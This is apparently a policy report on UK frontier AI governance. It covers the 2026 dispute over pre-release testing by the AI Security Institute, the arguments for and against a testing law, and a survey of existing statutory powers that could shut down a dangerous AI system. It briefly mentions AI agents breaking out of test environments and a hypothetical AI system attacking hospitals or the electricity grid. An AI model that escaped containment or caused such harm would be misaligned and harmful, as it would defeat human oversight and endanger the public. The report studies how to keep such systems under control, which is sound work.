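British customers had lost access to a frontier model for reasons unrelated to British law. On 7 July the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for technology this important. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that the committee also cited later limits on access to OpenAI's models.

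In the first week of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, to a set of American organisations without submitting it to AISI beforehand, which Jones describes as a first for the company. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Yet AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week.

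An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. He said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Astra three weeks earlier, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless American officials had already finished testing it.

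It is still unclear how far Anthropic was following orders. The White House did not reply to questions, Anthropic declined to comment, and Politico reported only that the company appeared to have agreed. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but Stan and Jones name only one model, Mythos 5.1.

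On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described this as a sign that Washington was softening towards international AI safety work. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would continue testing models before release. The Telegraph said he had lobbied for the change, but Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's, but Anthropic had been withholding Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, so for Anthropic the break lasted more than five weeks.

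Opponents of a law can fairly point out that diplomacy worked quickly. A British statute could not have forced the White House to change its mind, and a quarrel over one might have made Washington less willing to listen. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would hold, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

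Supporters of a law draw the opposite lesson from the same facts. Britain had kept testing voluntary to protect its access, as Reynolds recommends, and lost access anyway. According to Computer Weekly, MPs on the science committee were already worried in 2024 by reports that AISI could not get some models that developers had promised at Bletchley Park to share. Nobody suggested then that the American government had blocked access.

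The episode is poor evidence that a law would drive models away, because Britain had no such law. But a duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic was selling it only to American organisations. The duty would have applied only if Anthropic had later sought British customers. A law might have given the company a commercial reason to press Washington for permission, but this is speculation, since no such negotiation took place.

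### Rules for companies based abroad

Reynolds claimed that no single country could pass such a law because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He said this limited what Britain could do. He also compared two bad outcomes, having rules but nobody to apply them to and having many players but no rules.

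The argument that foreign ownership puts AI companies out of reach is wrong about Parliament's powers. Liam Byrne replied, as Constantin reported, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It does so for other imports. A Swiss drug company, for example, needs a licence before it can market a medicine here, even if its factory is in Basel. The Online Safety Act covers foreign websites with many British users. The government's new clause in the cyber bill would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world, so ministers cannot consistently argue that foreign companies are out of reach.

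Reynolds probably meant that such a law would not work, and here he has a better case. Customers reach models over the internet, so customs officers can't stop a model as they can a crate of medicine. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can't be recalled either, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more models in this form. Controls on sale would protect British customers from a bad product, but a criminal abroad could still attack a British hospital with a model that nobody sells in Britain.

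The objection is strongest against a private member's bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel took it up in September. If Narayan is right that nobody could build such a system here, the ban would stop hardly anyone for now.

### The select committee's case for a law

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee starts from the view that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide what risks society accepts and what safeguards it needs. At present, developers decide this for themselves. In October, MPs had heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who left over safety concerns, and then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control," Byrne said when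 he announced the inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

A British law could fill some of the committee's ten gaps much more easily than others when the developer is abroad.

| Gap identified by the committee | How far a British law could reach a developer based abroad |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Fully, for models on sale in Britain |
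| No statutory power to obtain access to models | Well, if access is a condition of sale; hardly at all for a model the company keeps out of Britain |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Well, if a company must produce an audit before it sells |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Poorly, except for work done in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's in London |
| No safety evidence required before release | Well, for releases in Britain |
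| No duty to report incidents | Partly; the duty is easy to impose, but concealment abroad is hard to detect |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Partly, for services supplied to Britain |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Poorly, once someone abroad has published the model |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Partly; a victim can sue here but may struggle to collect |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Well, for staff employed in Britain |

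A British law could enforce some measures reasonably well, including pre-release testing, the duty Reynolds rejected. It would be harder to enforce rules on what happens inside a company's own laboratories, including the problem that worries the committee, AI agents that have broken out of test environments.

The committee wants to protect and strengthen both the voluntary cooperation AISI depends on and the institute's ability to attract staff. If Parliament is to create powers to demand models and evidence without disturbing that cooperation, it would most naturally give them to a separate regulator, which AISI's scientists could advise without having to issue its orders.

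The report's weakness is that it proposes so much. The committee sets out five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, new criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. It may be right that none would be enough alone. But ministers lost the short bill of 2024 partly by adding copyright to it, and a programme this broad could be lost too. A bill covering only access to models and incident reporting would leave most of the ten gaps open but would have a much better chance of passing.

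### Growth and trust

Ministers present AI as the route to prosperity. Narayan told MPs in December 2025 that science, technology and AI would lead the country's future, and pointed to a package of reforms and investment meant to drive growth. The committee's own report cites estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over a decade, worth up to £38 billion of extra output annually. Scaled proportionally, the lowest estimate would be worth about £12 billion. If rules slowed adoption even a little, the losses would build up each year.

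But the OECD estimated how much AI might add to productivity, not how much a safety law would take away. The law Labour promised would also bind only the few companies that build frontier models, so a British accountancy firm that uses one would have no new obligations. The firm would suffer if models arrived late or if developers raised their prices to cover testing, though testing is likely to cost little compared with building a frontier model. Most of the growth argument therefore restates the access argument in economic terms.

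The committee counters that businesses and the public will not take up AI if they do not trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged trust. It also sees AI assurance, the testing and checking of other people's systems, as an export opportunity. A legal duty to have models tested would presumably bring the assurance industry customers.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights gives a more concrete reason why rules for developers might help British users. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often smaller and less able to spot a fault. A council has good reason to hesitate before buying a system if it cannot inspect it and would have to pay if it went wrong.

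The claim about trust is plausible, but adoption has been rising without a frontier AI law. By early September 2026, Business Matters, which published Jones's article, was reporting that AI use among small British businesses had more than doubled, to 47 per cent. Distrust might still keep hospitals, banks and other cautious buyers away, or a serious accident might turn other buyers against AI. The committee's argument is more convincing as a warning about that risk than as an explanation of what is holding adoption back now.

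### Defining a technology that keeps changing

An Act of Parliament can stay in force for decades, while the most capable AI models are out of date within months. A government witness told a parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the technology's direction, according to Parliament's transcript. The witness preferred initiatives such as the Regulatory Innovation Office and the AI Growth Lab, which could adapt the rules over time.

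The EU's AI Act illustrates the problem. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers have since learned to get more out of each calculation, and they can improve a finished model's performance by giving it longer to work on a problem. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model and catch a harmless one. There is also no settled science on which to base a replacement. Elizabeth Rough's House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety* (2026), calls AI safety an emerging concept and describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

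Ministers also cite their preference for regulating AI where people use it, even when asked about a narrow class of dangerous systems. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan's written answer of 28 April began with regulation at the point of use.

Parliament has long legislated for things it can't foresee. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors now apply that duty to machines that hadn't been invented in 1974. The committee's proposed duty on AI developers to prevent harm could work the same way. Parliament could instead pass the narrow Act that the Tony Blair Institute recommended, with the technical detail left to secondary legislation and the duties introduced in stages.

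Companies can't be sure what a broad duty requires until a regulator or a court explains it, and GovAI's findings suggest that such uncertainty can delay releases. If an Act leaves all the detail to ministers, Parliament has to approve powers without knowing how a future government will use them. But these are ordinary drafting problems, and ministers have accepted them in the cyber bill, where they also have to say which AI companies the new powers cover.

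The speed of the technology is also a reason to start early. Ministers took sixteen months just to introduce the cyber bill. If they wait until a danger is clear enough to define precisely, they will probably be too late to legislate for it.

### Waiting for the Manchester Compact

Burnham's alternative is the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to agree through the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, where almost all the leading developers are. If both governments accepted the same safety rules, no company could escape those rules by avoiding Britain, and no country would lose business by going first. Reynolds described much of the AI race as competition between those two powers, and a British law would not change that.

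Britain has some standing to try. Ritchie and his colleagues at GovAI describe it as a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety. The American position may be changing too. Reuters reported in October that President Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, but that his AI task force had just told developers they must report security incidents.

The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so Burnham would need a separate treaty to create firm obligations. Governments usually take several years to negotiate a treaty, and the country holding the G20 presidency sets the agenda for only one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes a dramatic shift in politics since 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, and an American federal government that has actively opposed attempts by individual states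 to regulate frontier AI.

Britain would still need a law if the compact succeeded. A treaty does not by itself place duties on companies in the United Kingdom, so Parliament has to give it effect. Britain signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but it needed the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 to give international inspectors the right to enter British sites. If the Manchester Compact required developers to submit their models for testing, ministers would have to bring Parliament a bill very similar to the one they have declined to write.

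Britain can legislate without waiting for a treaty. Parliament made computer hacking a crime in 1990, eleven years before the Council of Europe opened its convention on cybercrime for signature. The committee wants Britain to pursue both a domestic law and an international agreement, and it published a call for evidence on a global convention alongside its report. In the week before Reynolds's interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm. Britain could make that case abroad with more authority if it already required such tests at home, but it would then have less to offer in return for other countries' agreement.

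### What companies and the public want

Some companies have asked for binding rules. CSIS notes that in 2023 OpenAI publicly argued for governments to license frontier models, which would require a company to get official permission to build or release one. Since a licence is a heavier burden than a test, this makes it harder to believe that any British duty would drive developers away.

OpenAI also stood to gain from the idea. It was already ahead, and it could afford lawyers and safety staff that a new competitor could not. A company that helps design the rules can steer them towards what it already does, and publicly supporting regulation helps its reputation even if no law follows. The proposal could still be right, but the company's support doesn't prove that a licensing scheme would be effective, so ministers should judge it on its merits. The call is also more than three years old,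 and a company that supports licensing in principle may not support a particular British duty.

The people around these companies disagree about much more than licensing. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence, but that he believed the company was trying its best. Anyone who accepts his estimate will consider a delay of a few weeks in a model's British launch very minor compared with that risk.

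Lord Holmes brought public opinion into the parliamentary debate in June, when he told the Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, considered the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (transcript at Parallel Parliament). This is the institute's judgement, and the quotation doesn't give how many people hold a view, how firmly they hold it, or what question they answered.

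Poll results on this subject depend heavily on the wording of the question. Few people have a reason to say no if a pollster asks whether companies should have to test powerful AI for safety before releasing it. Reynolds's case rests on a trade-off, so to test it fairly, a pollster would have to ask whether people would still want the law if new models then reached Britain months late, or never. A large majority on the easy question would show that voters like the aim of Labour's promise, but not that they would accept the delayed or lost access Reynolds fears, or that they think it would happen.

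### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

The EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, so better evidence is coming on whether developers would withhold models from a country that required testing. The commercial half of Reynolds's argument will look weak if the leading companies keep launching in the EU on the same day as in the United States, but he will have the evidence he now lacks if they start to hold models back. Europe is a much bigger market than Britain, so companies might accept rules there that they would reject in Britain. Their response to the EU's rules would still be far more relevant than delays caused by data protection law.

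How Washington would react to a British statute is also a question of fact, but data can't settle it. American policy on sharing models with Britain changed at least twice between June and October 2026. Ministers may know things from private conversations that they can't publish, and that possibility deserves some weight. They could still tell Byrne's committee in confidence whether any company or American official has threatened to cut off access over a testing law.

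Evidence could in principle also settle the dispute about trust and adoption. Researchers could ask firms that have not adopted AI what is stopping them, and whether independent tests of the model would change their minds.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Reynolds gives great weight to having the newest models, and Byrne to public control over the companies that sell them. A minister might think even a one-in-ten chance of losing access too high a risk for a testing law, because so much of the economy would depend on the models, while an opponent who accepted the same odds might take that risk because an untested model could do irreversible damage. The committee's central claim, that Parliament and not the developers should decide which risks are acceptable, is a view about who ought to hold power, which studies of release dates can neither support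 nor refute.

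## Existing powers that could be used against a dangerous AI system

In an AI emergency, officials would have to start with the Acts already in force, partly because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations only if relying on existing law would risk serious delay or might not work well enough.

Parliament wrote the existing Acts for other dangers, so officials have to look for something the AI system depends on in Britain. It needs a building, electricity and a network connection, and it has an owner and usually customers. Ministers and regulators have some power over all of these.

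### Thirteen powers compared

Most of the Acts give their powers to "the Secretary of State", which in law means any of the senior cabinet ministers with that title. An Order in Council is an order that the King makes on ministers' advice at a meeting of the Privy Council.

| Power | Who acts | Legal trigger | What they can order | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Act 1976, energy-saving order | Secretary of State | Saving energy appears desirable | Limits or a ban on using electricity, at named premises if necessary | After consultation, with no minimum period |
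| Energy Act 1976, reserve powers | The King in Council, then the Secretary of State | An actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies | Directions to any business on its use of fuel or electricity | Four days in 2000 |
| Electricity Act 1989, section 96 | Secretary of State | Security of electricity installations, or an emergency likely to disrupt supplies | An electricity company must do, or not do, a particular thing | Possibly the same day, after consulting the company |
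| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 22 | A health and safety inspector | A work activity risks serious personal injury | Stop the activity | At once |
| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Secretary of State, through Ofcom | Public safety, public health or national security | Suspend or restrict a network or communications service | Possibly the same day |
| Communications Act 2003, vendor directions | Secretary of State | National security | Telecoms companies must limit or stop their use of a designated supplier | Months |
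| Investigatory Powers Act 2016, national security notice | Secretary of State, with a judicial commissioner's approval | National security | A telecoms operator must take specified steps | Days, or longer if the operator asks for a review |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Secretary of State | Someone gains control of a company or asset, creating a national security risk | Block or undo the deal, or attach conditions | Interim orders early; up to 30 working days for the first full assessment |
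| Export Control Act 2002 | Secretary of State | Technology on a control list, or a suspected weapons use | No transfer abroad without a licence | At once for a suspected weapons use; weeks for a new rule |
| Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 | Secretary of State or Treasury | Suspected involvement in activity that sanctions regulations cover | Freeze assets, ban dealings, block online services | Days if suitable regulations exist |
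| Data Protection Act 2018, enforcement notice | Information Commissioner's Office | A breach of data protection law | Stop using personal data | 24 hours if urgent |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom, and a court for blocking | A covered service fails in its duties | Fines and corrective steps; a court can order blocking | Usually months |
| General Product Safety Regulations 2005 | Trading standards officers or the Secretary of State | An unsafe consumer product | Suspend sales, withdraw or recall | At once |

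A minister can ask Ofcom or the Information Commissioner's Office to take enforcement action, but generally cannot order them to. Section 132 is an exception because it requires Ofcom to carry out the minister's decision.

| Power | Penalty for disobeying | Route of challenge | Reach over a company abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving order | Fine | Judicial review; either House can annul the order | Its sites in the UK |
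| Energy Act reserve powers | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Judicial review | Its sites and activities in the UK |
| Electricity Act, section 96 | None in the section itself; a court could order compliance | Judicial review | None, unless it generates or supplies electricity here |
| Health and safety notice | Up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both | Employment tribunal | Its work in Great Britain |
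| Communications Act, section 132 | Unlimited fine | Objections to Ofcom afterwards, then legal action | Networks and services it provides here |
| Vendor directions | Up to 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day | Judicial review | Indirect: its British telecoms customers must obey |
| National security notice | Court order to comply | Review by the minister; Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Only operators in the UK |
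| National Security and Investment Act | Up to five years in prison; civil fines up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Judicial review, normally within 28 days | Yes, if it does business in the UK |
| Export controls | Up to ten years in prison | Appeal against a licence refusal; judicial review | Transfers out of the UK, and some help by British people abroad |
| Sanctions | Up to seven years in prison for breaching an asset freeze | Ministerial review, then the High Court | Indirect: people in Britain must stop dealing with it |
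| Data protection notice | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | First-tier Tribunal | Yes, if it offers services to people in the UK |
| Online Safety Act | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Upper Tribunal, or the court that ordered blocking | Yes, if the service has enough links with the UK |
| Product safety notice | Up to 12 months in prison, a fine, or both | Magistrates' court | Mostly through importers and sellers here |

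### Cutting off a data centre's electricity

The Energy Act 1976 comes closest to giving ministers the power to switch off a data centre. It lets the Secretary of State regulate or prohibit the use of electricity, and an order can apply to "particular persons, premises or undertakings", so it could cover a single building.

A minister who thinks it desirable to save energy can restrict electricity use at any time, after consulting organisations that represent the affected consumers and suppliers. To use the Act's full powers, ministers need an Order in Council declaring that an actual or threatened emergency affects fuel or electricity supplies, or that Britain must act to meet its obligations to the International Energy Agency.

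While that order is in force, the minister can give directions to any business that uses electricity. The Act allows a direction to forbid use "for specified purposes or during specified periods". A minister could therefore let a data centre power its cooling and fire alarms but forbid it to power the processors that run a particular AI system. A company that disobeyed without a reasonable excuse would commit a crime, and so would a director whose consent or neglect led to it.

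The minister can also authorise suppliers and users of electricity to disregard contracts that involve it. Data centre operators promise their customers near-continuous service. An authorisation would probably protect them from claims for breaking that promise, although nobody seems to have tested this on a contract for computing.

Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 lets the minister direct an electricity company to do a particular thing, such as disconnecting a site. The company must have a licence or an exemption to generate or supply electricity, and the minister must consult it first. The purpose must be to protect electricity installations or to reduce the effects of an emergency likely to disrupt supplies. The minister must give Parliament a copy of the direction, but can keep it secret on grounds of national security.

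The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) explains how officials would use the two Acts. A section 96 direction requires only an administrative decision, so a minister could give one by letter without involving the Privy Council. But a network company can cut only a data centre's mains supply, and most large data centres have diesel generators. Stopping the generators would require an Energy Act direction to the data centre's operator, and that direction could cover diesel as well as electricity.

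The code is also designed to share out a shortage, not to cut off one customer indefinitely. It divides each local network into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand, and disconnects them in turn for three hours at a time to spread the disruption as evenly as possible. Engineers could cut off a single data centre fairly easily if it had its own high-voltage circuit, but if it shared one, its neighbours would lose power too. The code also protects sites where a power cut would endanger lives or essential services, and a data centre that held hospital records as well as running an AI system might qualify.

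Health and safety law is a less likely route, but danger to people can trigger its powers. An inspector who believes that a work activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can ban it immediately, and the ban stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it. Employers' general duty also covers people outside their workforce, so an inspector could argue that an employer breached it by running an AI system that was attacking hospitals. The argument is much weaker for a model that somebody might misuse next month, and inspectors have little experience of judging such a risk.

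### The fuel protests of September 2000

Ministers first used the Energy Act's reserve powers during the fuel protests of 2000. Protesters blockaded the Stanlow refinery in Cheshire on 7 September, and the oil companies warned that similar action elsewhere could quickly disrupt supplies. The Queen made the Order in Council on 11 September. The energy minister, Helen Liddell, told the Commons that it took effect the same day, before ministers had laid it before Parliament (Hansard, 2000).

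An order of this kind lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, but days in long recesses do not count towards the 28. MPs were away until 23 October, so ministers could keep their powers without a vote until 19 November, ten weeks after the order. The Lords approved the order on 7 November, and MPs debated it six days later. Ministers who used the Act against an AI system in August could go almost as long without a vote.

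Ministers got the powers quickly but had trouble using them. The first follow-up order, at 4 p.m. on 12 September, listed petrol stations and depots that should receive fuel first. Ministers replaced or amended it five times by 6 p.m. on 15 September, according to the Conservative spokesman Nick Gibb. The Liquid and Gaseous Fuel (Designated Filling Stations and Fuel Depots) (No. 3) Order 2000 took effect at 5 p.m. on 14 September and, by Gibb's account, was replaced at 7 p.m. Liddell blamed many of the problems on how quickly ministers had to act.

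Ministers also chose not to give binding directions. Lord Sainsbury of Turville told the Lords that they had left the arrangements to local authorities and the police, who knew local conditions (Hansard, 2000). Gibb argued that the orders had no legal effect, because they listed petrol stations without saying who could buy fuel there.

Obtaining the reserve powers would probably take ministers about four days, and might take less if officials had a draft ready. Ministers would also need to know which buildings the AI system was running in, and a cloud company can move a model to another data centre in much less than four days.

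### Networks and the people who run them

The trigger in section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 suits AI much better because it covers threats to public safety, public health and national security. A Secretary of State who reasonably believes it necessary can require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or communications service. The company can object afterwards.

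The section applies to companies that carry communications, such as broadband providers, and to those that provide facilities associated with networks. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet is generally neither, so a minister would have to act against a company between the developer and its users, perhaps by cutting the connection to a data centre. The minister might also try to restrict broadband companies' right to provide internet access so that it no longer covered the developer's addresses. There is no well-known precedent for using the section this way.

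Cutting the connection instead of the power keeps the machines running, so engineers can still examine what the AI system is doing and what it has changed. But an operator could lose remote control of its own equipment, and every other customer on that connection would be cut off.

Parliament added vendor directions to the Communications Act in 2021, mainly so that ministers could remove the Chinese company Huawei from British phone networks. Ministers must first designate a supplier as a national security risk. They can then order telecoms companies to limit or stop their use of its products, normally after giving the supplier and the companies a chance to respond, as Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. Ministers announced in July 2020 that Huawei had to leave the 5G networks, but they couldn't compel this until Parliament amended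 the Act in November 2021. In October 2022 they issued the binding direction to 35 telecoms companies, which have until the end of 2027 to finish removing Huawei.

Ministers could use the same power to stop a phone company from running its network with a dangerous AI model, but not to stop banks or hospitals from using the model. Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend a similar power to other critical sectors.

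A national security notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is more flexible. A minister can use one to require a telecoms operator in the United Kingdom to take any steps the minister considers necessary for national security, including steps to deal with an emergency. A judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve the notice. The Act defines a telecoms operator broadly enough that a cloud company, and perhaps a chatbot provider, could be one.

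The operator may refer the notice back to the minister for review and need not comply with the disputed parts in the meantime. The power is therefore useful when a company wants legal cover to cooperate, but slow when a company resists. Operators may not disclose a notice without permission, so outsiders cannot tell how ministers use the power. Successive governments used an older version, in the Telecommunications Act 1984, to collect phone records in bulk for years before the government admitted it in November 2015.

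### Owners, exports and sanctions

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the minister intervene when somebody gains control of a company or an asset. Assets include software, so licensing a model may count as acquiring an asset. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing computer-vision technology to a Chinese company.

Ministers took longer over Newport Wafer Fab, a semiconductor factory in Wales. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, completed its takeover in July 2021. Ministers called the deal in for review in May 2022 and ordered Nexperia to sell most of its stake that November. A new owner took over in March 2024. Ministers can make an interim order to stop the parties from pre-empting the decision, but they need a deal to review, so they have no power under this Act over a developer that built its own model and has not sold it.

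The Export Control Act 2002 applies when technology leaves Britain, including by electronic transfer. It could stop Google DeepMind from sending a model's parameters abroad if the model fell within the controls, or if officials suspected the recipient would use it to develop weapons of mass destruction. It does not cover a model sent to Britain from California, and the controls generally exempt technology already in the public domain, such as a published open-weight model.

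Sanctions are the best British precedent for blocking a foreign online service at short notice. In late April 2022, nine weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ministers changed the Russia sanctions regulations to require social media companies, internet providers and app stores to take reasonable steps to block services from designated organisations. On 4 May they designated the companies behind RT and Sputnik, two Russian state news outlets. The government spent most of the nine weeks deciding and drafting, and the blocking rules applied within a week of the new regulations.

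The Russia regulations exist to put pressure on Russia over Ukraine, so ministers could not use them to sanction an American AI company. They would have to make new regulations for a purpose that the 2018 Act allows, such as national security, and Parliament would have to approve these soon afterwards. Ministers could act faster under the existing cyber sanctions, which cover people involved in harmful cyber activity, including by supplying technology that could contribute to it. An asset freeze would stop British customers from paying the developer, but would not by itself block a free service.

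A government might sanction a Chinese developer that ignored its warnings. It is very hard to imagine a government sanctioning OpenAI or Anthropic, given how Britain regained access to their unreleased models in October 2026.

### Services offered to people in Britain

Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that existing regulators were "already acting" on AI (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*). She cited guidance on data protection and a trial scheme for AI in medical devices, neither of which involves ordering anyone to stop. The regulators do have powers to give such orders, and the data protection power works fastest.

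The Information Commissioner's Office can order a company that breaks data protection law to stop using personal data. A chatbot can hardly work without the personal data that its users type in, so such an order can amount to a ban. On 30 March 2023, Italy's regulator, acting under a European regulation that British law still closely follows, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy almost at once and restored it on 28 April, after changing its privacy controls.

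The British regulator has been slower. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, because it suspected that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI in Britain, but Snap redid the assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without issuing one. The regulator did not treat this case as an emergency. When it judges a matter urgent, it can require compliance after 24 hours, even if the company appeals.

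Foreign ownership does not in principle prevent a British regulator from acting against a company. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, challenged a British fine and enforcement notice from May 2022, arguing that its business lay outside the regulator's jurisdiction. A tribunal agreed in 2023, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025. By then the dispute over jurisdiction alone had lasted more than three years.

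The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with one another and services that search the web, so it covers some chatbots but may not cover others. Ofcom can fine a company that neglects its duties on illegal content or children's safety. It can also ask a court to order internet providers and app stores to block the service. A judge can grant an interim order before Ofcom finishes its investigation, but needs evidence that the company has probably broken one of those duties, and a model's ability to hack does not count as illegal content.

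Parliament and ministers wrote product safety law mainly for physical goods. Trading standards officers could quickly take a dangerous AI toy off the shelves, and the medicines regulator can act against software that doctors use to diagnose patients. Neither could use those powers against a general-purpose model that people reach through a website.

### Using a power for the wrong purpose

Suppose AISI told ministers on a Friday that a model running in a British data centre could help a novice make a biological weapon. The energy secretary could consult the industry over the weekend and sign an order on Monday forbidding the data centre to use electricity, giving energy saving as the official reason. The order would fit the wording of the Energy Act but would almost certainly be unlawful.

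The company could ask for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted within the law. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that ministers must use a power to promote the policy and objects of the Act that grants it. The Energy Act's stated subject is "the nation's resources and use of energy". Parliament did not grant this power for preventing biological weapons, though that is a much better reason to turn off a data centre than saving electricity.

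Courts have applied the rule to senior ministers on matters of state. In 1994 the High Court ruled that the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, had acted unlawfully when he approved British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The Act he relied on allowed him to spend money on developing other countries' economies, and the judges found the project so uneconomic that it did not qualify. His wider diplomatic and commercial reasons could not make the spending lawful.

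A minister may use a power for more than one purpose. In 1905 the House of Lords ruled for Westminster's council, which had built public lavatories under a street with a subway that pedestrians could also use to cross the road. The council had power to build lavatories but not a subway, and it won because the lavatories were a genuine purpose, not a pretext for the subway. By the same reasoning, ministers would have a strong case for using the Energy Act against an AI system that was attacking the electricity grid. There would be a real emergency affecting electricity, and turning off the system's data centre would protect supplies as well as stop the system.

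Judges give ministers considerable latitude in assessing how serious a threat to national security is. In 2024, for example, the High Court rejected a challenge by LetterOne, an investment firm with sanctioned Russian shareholders, to an order that it sell a regional broadband company. But judges decide for themselves what an Act allows. The government must also be candid with the court about its reasons, so a minister who had told reporters about an AI emergency could not easily claim in court that the order was meant to save electricity.

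An unlawful order can still work for a while, because the company would normally have to obey it until a court set it aside. The company could ask a judge to suspend the order within hours, but the judge would weigh its losses against the danger to the public, and few judges would want to let a system be turned back on despite a warning from AISI. A minister might gain several days this way, which could be enough to find a fix or make emergency regulations.

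Issuing an invalid order would also be a risk for the minister. If the government prosecuted a company for refusing to obey, the company could argue in its defence that the order was invalid. A minister who knowingly acted unlawfully could expose the government to a claim for damages. The department's lawyers would raise these risks before the minister signed, and the argument could use up much of the time the order was meant to save.

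### What no existing power allows

No minister or regulator has a clear power to order a developer to stop training, withdraw or delete a model because the model itself is dangerous. Existing powers are weakest before anyone has been hurt. If the developer of the model near Slough planned to release it the following week, there would be no electricity emergency, no takeover to review and perhaps no misuse of personal data. A minister could try to use section 132 to block British users' access to the model, but the release would still be lawful.

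AISI has no power to demand a model for testing, or the logs that would show what an AI agent had done. The Information Commissioner's Office can require information about personal data, and Ofcom can require information about online safety, but neither has a general power to demand such evidence. The minister would therefore often have to rely on the developer's account when deciding whether the legal trigger was met.

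None of the powers covers what happens after a shutdown. A direction under the Energy Act would have to end when the energy emergency did, even if the developer had not fixed the problem. The debate in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that in June 2026 MPs considered an amendment requiring data centre operators to install shutdown equipment, rehearse a shutdown, and take steps to prevent a recurrence before restarting. Under current law, a minister could order a shutdown without knowing whether the operator could carry it out safely.

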